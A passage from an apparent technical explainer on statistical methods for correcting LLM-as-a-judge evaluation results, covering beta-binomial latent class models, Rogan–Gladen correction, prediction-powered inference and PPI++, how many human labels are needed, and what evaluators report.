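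A latent class model treats the true label as hidden and infers the error rates from the pattern of votes. Suppose every text gets N independent votes. Texts that deserve a no should collect yeses at the false acceptance rate, a, and the others at the sensitivity, s. The number of yeses, k, then follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

P(k) = (1 − t) Bin(k; N, a) + t Bin(k; N, s).

The counts form two clusters, whose positions give the error rates and whose sizes give the true rate.

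This method fails when votes are correlated. The vote counts then cluster at zero and N, as they would for a nearly perfect judge, so the estimated error rates are too low. Zhang and Martinez applied the method to all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. It underestimated the total error rate every time, with a median shortfall of 0.31, and its 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

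Their beta-binomial model lets each text have its own chance of a yes. The chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with mean a for texts that deserve a no and mean s for the rest:

P(k) = (1 − t) BetaBin(k; N, ac, (1 − a)c) + t BetaBin(k; N, sc, (1 − s)c), where c = (1 − r)/r.

When r is close to 0, c is large and all texts in a class have nearly the same chance, so the formula reduces to the binomial one. When r is close to 1, almost every text's chance is near 0 or 1.

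The model needs at least five votes per text, because with four, two different sets of error rates can fit the counts equally well. It also has to assume that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Without that assumption, a judge that accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, on a set where 60 percent are right, produces the same counts as a judge that accepts 30 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones on a set where 40 percent are right.

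That assumption failed for all seven judges on the harder dataset when the prompt left out the reference answer. They accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, with gaps from −0.32 to −0.10. Only 24 of the answers were right, so these gaps are imprecise.

On VerifyBench, the beta-binomial model's 95 percent intervals for the true rate and the false acceptance rate each contained the actual value in 19 of 21 cases. But the intervals for the false acceptance rate were 0.53 wide on average, over half the possible range. The table gives the model's results on both datasets. AUROC measures how well the model ranked individual answers.

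| Acceptance gap | Cases | Average error in the true rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points | 0.48 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points | 0.70 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points | 0.85 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points | 0.96 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because, when half the answers are right, the raw yes rate of a judge with a gap above 0.8 is at most 10 points off.

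The beta-binomial estimate is also less accurate when correlation is high. In simulations with a true rate of 30 percent, a gap of 0.75 and ten votes per text, it was off by 1.6 points on average at r = 0.5, compared with 6.6 for majority voting. At r = 0.9 it was off by 8.2 points, the same as a single run. Six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7 under the benchmark's own prompt, so most of them don't meet the conditions in which the method works best.

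### Correcting with human labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference uses them to estimate the judge's average error directly. Suppose a judge outputs yes for 72 percent of a large set of unlabelled texts. On 100 randomly chosen texts from the same source, it outputs yes for 68 and people say yes to 60. The judge's rate on this sample is 8 points too high, so prediction-powered inference corrects the 72 percent to 64 percent.

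A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on labelled texts + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled texts − judge's rate on labelled texts).

In the example this is 60 + 4λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Software chooses the λ that minimises the variance, and that λ shrinks towards zero as the gap does. A useless judge therefore does little harm to the estimate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by a number close to zero.

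Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for yes-or-no labels in large samples, no method can be more precise than a well-tuned PPI++ without making further assumptions. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the three. In their simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

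Zhang and Martinez compared several methods on simulated data with 500 texts, ten votes each, r = 0.5 and a true rate of 30 percent. People had labelled 50 texts chosen at random. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Method | Gap 0.75 | Gap 0.20 | Gap −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 human labels alone | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
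| Beta-binomial model with the labels | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Beta-binomial model without labels | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| Majority vote | 6.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |

The beta-binomial model has an advantage here because it generated the data. Even so, with a gap of 0.20, adding the judge's 5,000 verdicts barely improved the model's estimate over using the 50 labels alone.

Real judges can be that weak. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and measured gaps of only 0.14 to 0.46. With human labels for 10 percent of the 414 to 494 comparisons, 90 percent intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. A standard interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

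Labels improve the estimated rate but not the judge's verdicts on individual answers. When a judge accepts right and wrong answers almost equally often, labels on other answers can't show whether a given answer is right.

### How many labels

The value of a judge depends on R², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. For yes-or-no verdicts,

R² = J² × t(1 − t) / (y(1 − y)).

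If people label n of N texts at random, the labels and the judge together are worth about

n / (1 − R²(1 − n/N))

human labels. Take 2,000 answers, half of them right, with 100 labelled. Gemma 3 1B has an R² of about 0.015 and raises the value of the 100 labels to 101. Qwen3 32B has an R² of about 0.75 and raises it to about 350.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan studies. To match the precision of 200 human labels with a judge whose R² is 0.70, an evaluator needs 65 human labels if the judge rates 2,000 texts, or 100 if it rates 400. The evaluator needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 labels however many texts the judge rates. If the judge is much better on some kinds of text than on others, Kim recommends labelling more of the kinds it rates badly, though the largest saving in the paper's examples was 12.9 percent.

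Estimating a true rate near 50 percent to within 5 points either way would take about 384 human labels without a model judge. If Qwen3 32B also judged 10,000 texts, about 100 human labels would be enough. With Gemma 3 1B as the judge, it would still take about 380.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition compared, and never fewer than 15. Thirty labels are enough for the method to work but not for a precise estimate. Even with Qwen3 32B, the margin would be about 9 points either way. Arawjo also advises aiming for an R² of at least 0.4 and using the human labels alone if it is below 0.2. When half the texts deserve a yes and the two error rates are equal, these R² values correspond to gaps of about 0.63 and 0.45.

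Estimating a true rate with a judge and the Rogan–Gladen correction can take more human labels than having people do all the judging. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the variance formula in a paper by Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that an interval 0.1 wide needs about 640 labels when the true rate is 50 percent, compared with 384 without a judge. The paper estimates that about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 0.1 for the same judge, but its example has an observed yes rate of 30 percent. That equals the judge's false acceptance rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

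Their analysis also shows that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a gap of at least 0.71 before this correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### When the error rates shift

Evaluators often want to use old labels to correct a judge's results on new texts. Suppose people labelled a set in which 75 percent of answers were right, and the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge would have said yes to 75 percent of that set, so prediction-powered inference would make no correction. If only 50 percent of the new answers are right, the judge says yes to 60 percent of them, and prediction-powered inference still gives an estimate of 60 percent. The Rogan–Gladen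 correction gives the right figure, (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50 percent. This is why Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it despite its wider intervals.

That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change as well. If the false acceptance rate rises from 30 to 36 percent on the new answers, the judge says yes to 63 percent of them, and the corrected estimate is 55 percent instead of 50. The correction divides by 0.6, so a 3-point rise in the share of yes answers raises the estimate by 5 points.

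A judge's error rates can differ between two models even when both answer the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's gap was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
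|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the estimate less accurate than the raw result and put its entire interval on the wrong side of zero. PPI++ had the right sign but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

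Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's gap differs between the models before applying the same error rates to them. This check can miss a problem when the models are close. On mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and the interval for the difference between the gaps included zero. Yet the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

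Evaluators are safer drawing the labelled texts at random from the texts under evaluation, separately for each system. The labelled sample then has the same true rate and error rates as the rest, apart from sampling error. This requires more labels, and evaluators can't reuse the labelled texts they used to tune the judge's prompt. Arawjo warns that even informal tuning makes the judge look better on those texts than it will on others.

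### What to report

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias. The network represents nine countries and the European Union. Arawjo objects that official calls for better statistics often leave evaluators to choose the methods themselves.

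Between them, the checklists by Arawjo and Fiedler cover the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, how the evaluator chose the texts for labelling, the correction used, and a confidence interval with the sources of error it includes. Fiedler also asks for the sensitivity, specificity and gap, each with its own interval, and, for comparisons, the difference between the gaps. Arawjo also asks for R² and the number of human labels the combined data are worth.

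A judge's count needs correcting even when its agreement with people is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations with a biased judge, Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect. Significance tests on the raw yes-or-no verdicts still showed a difference that didn't exist about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. When the gap is small, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.
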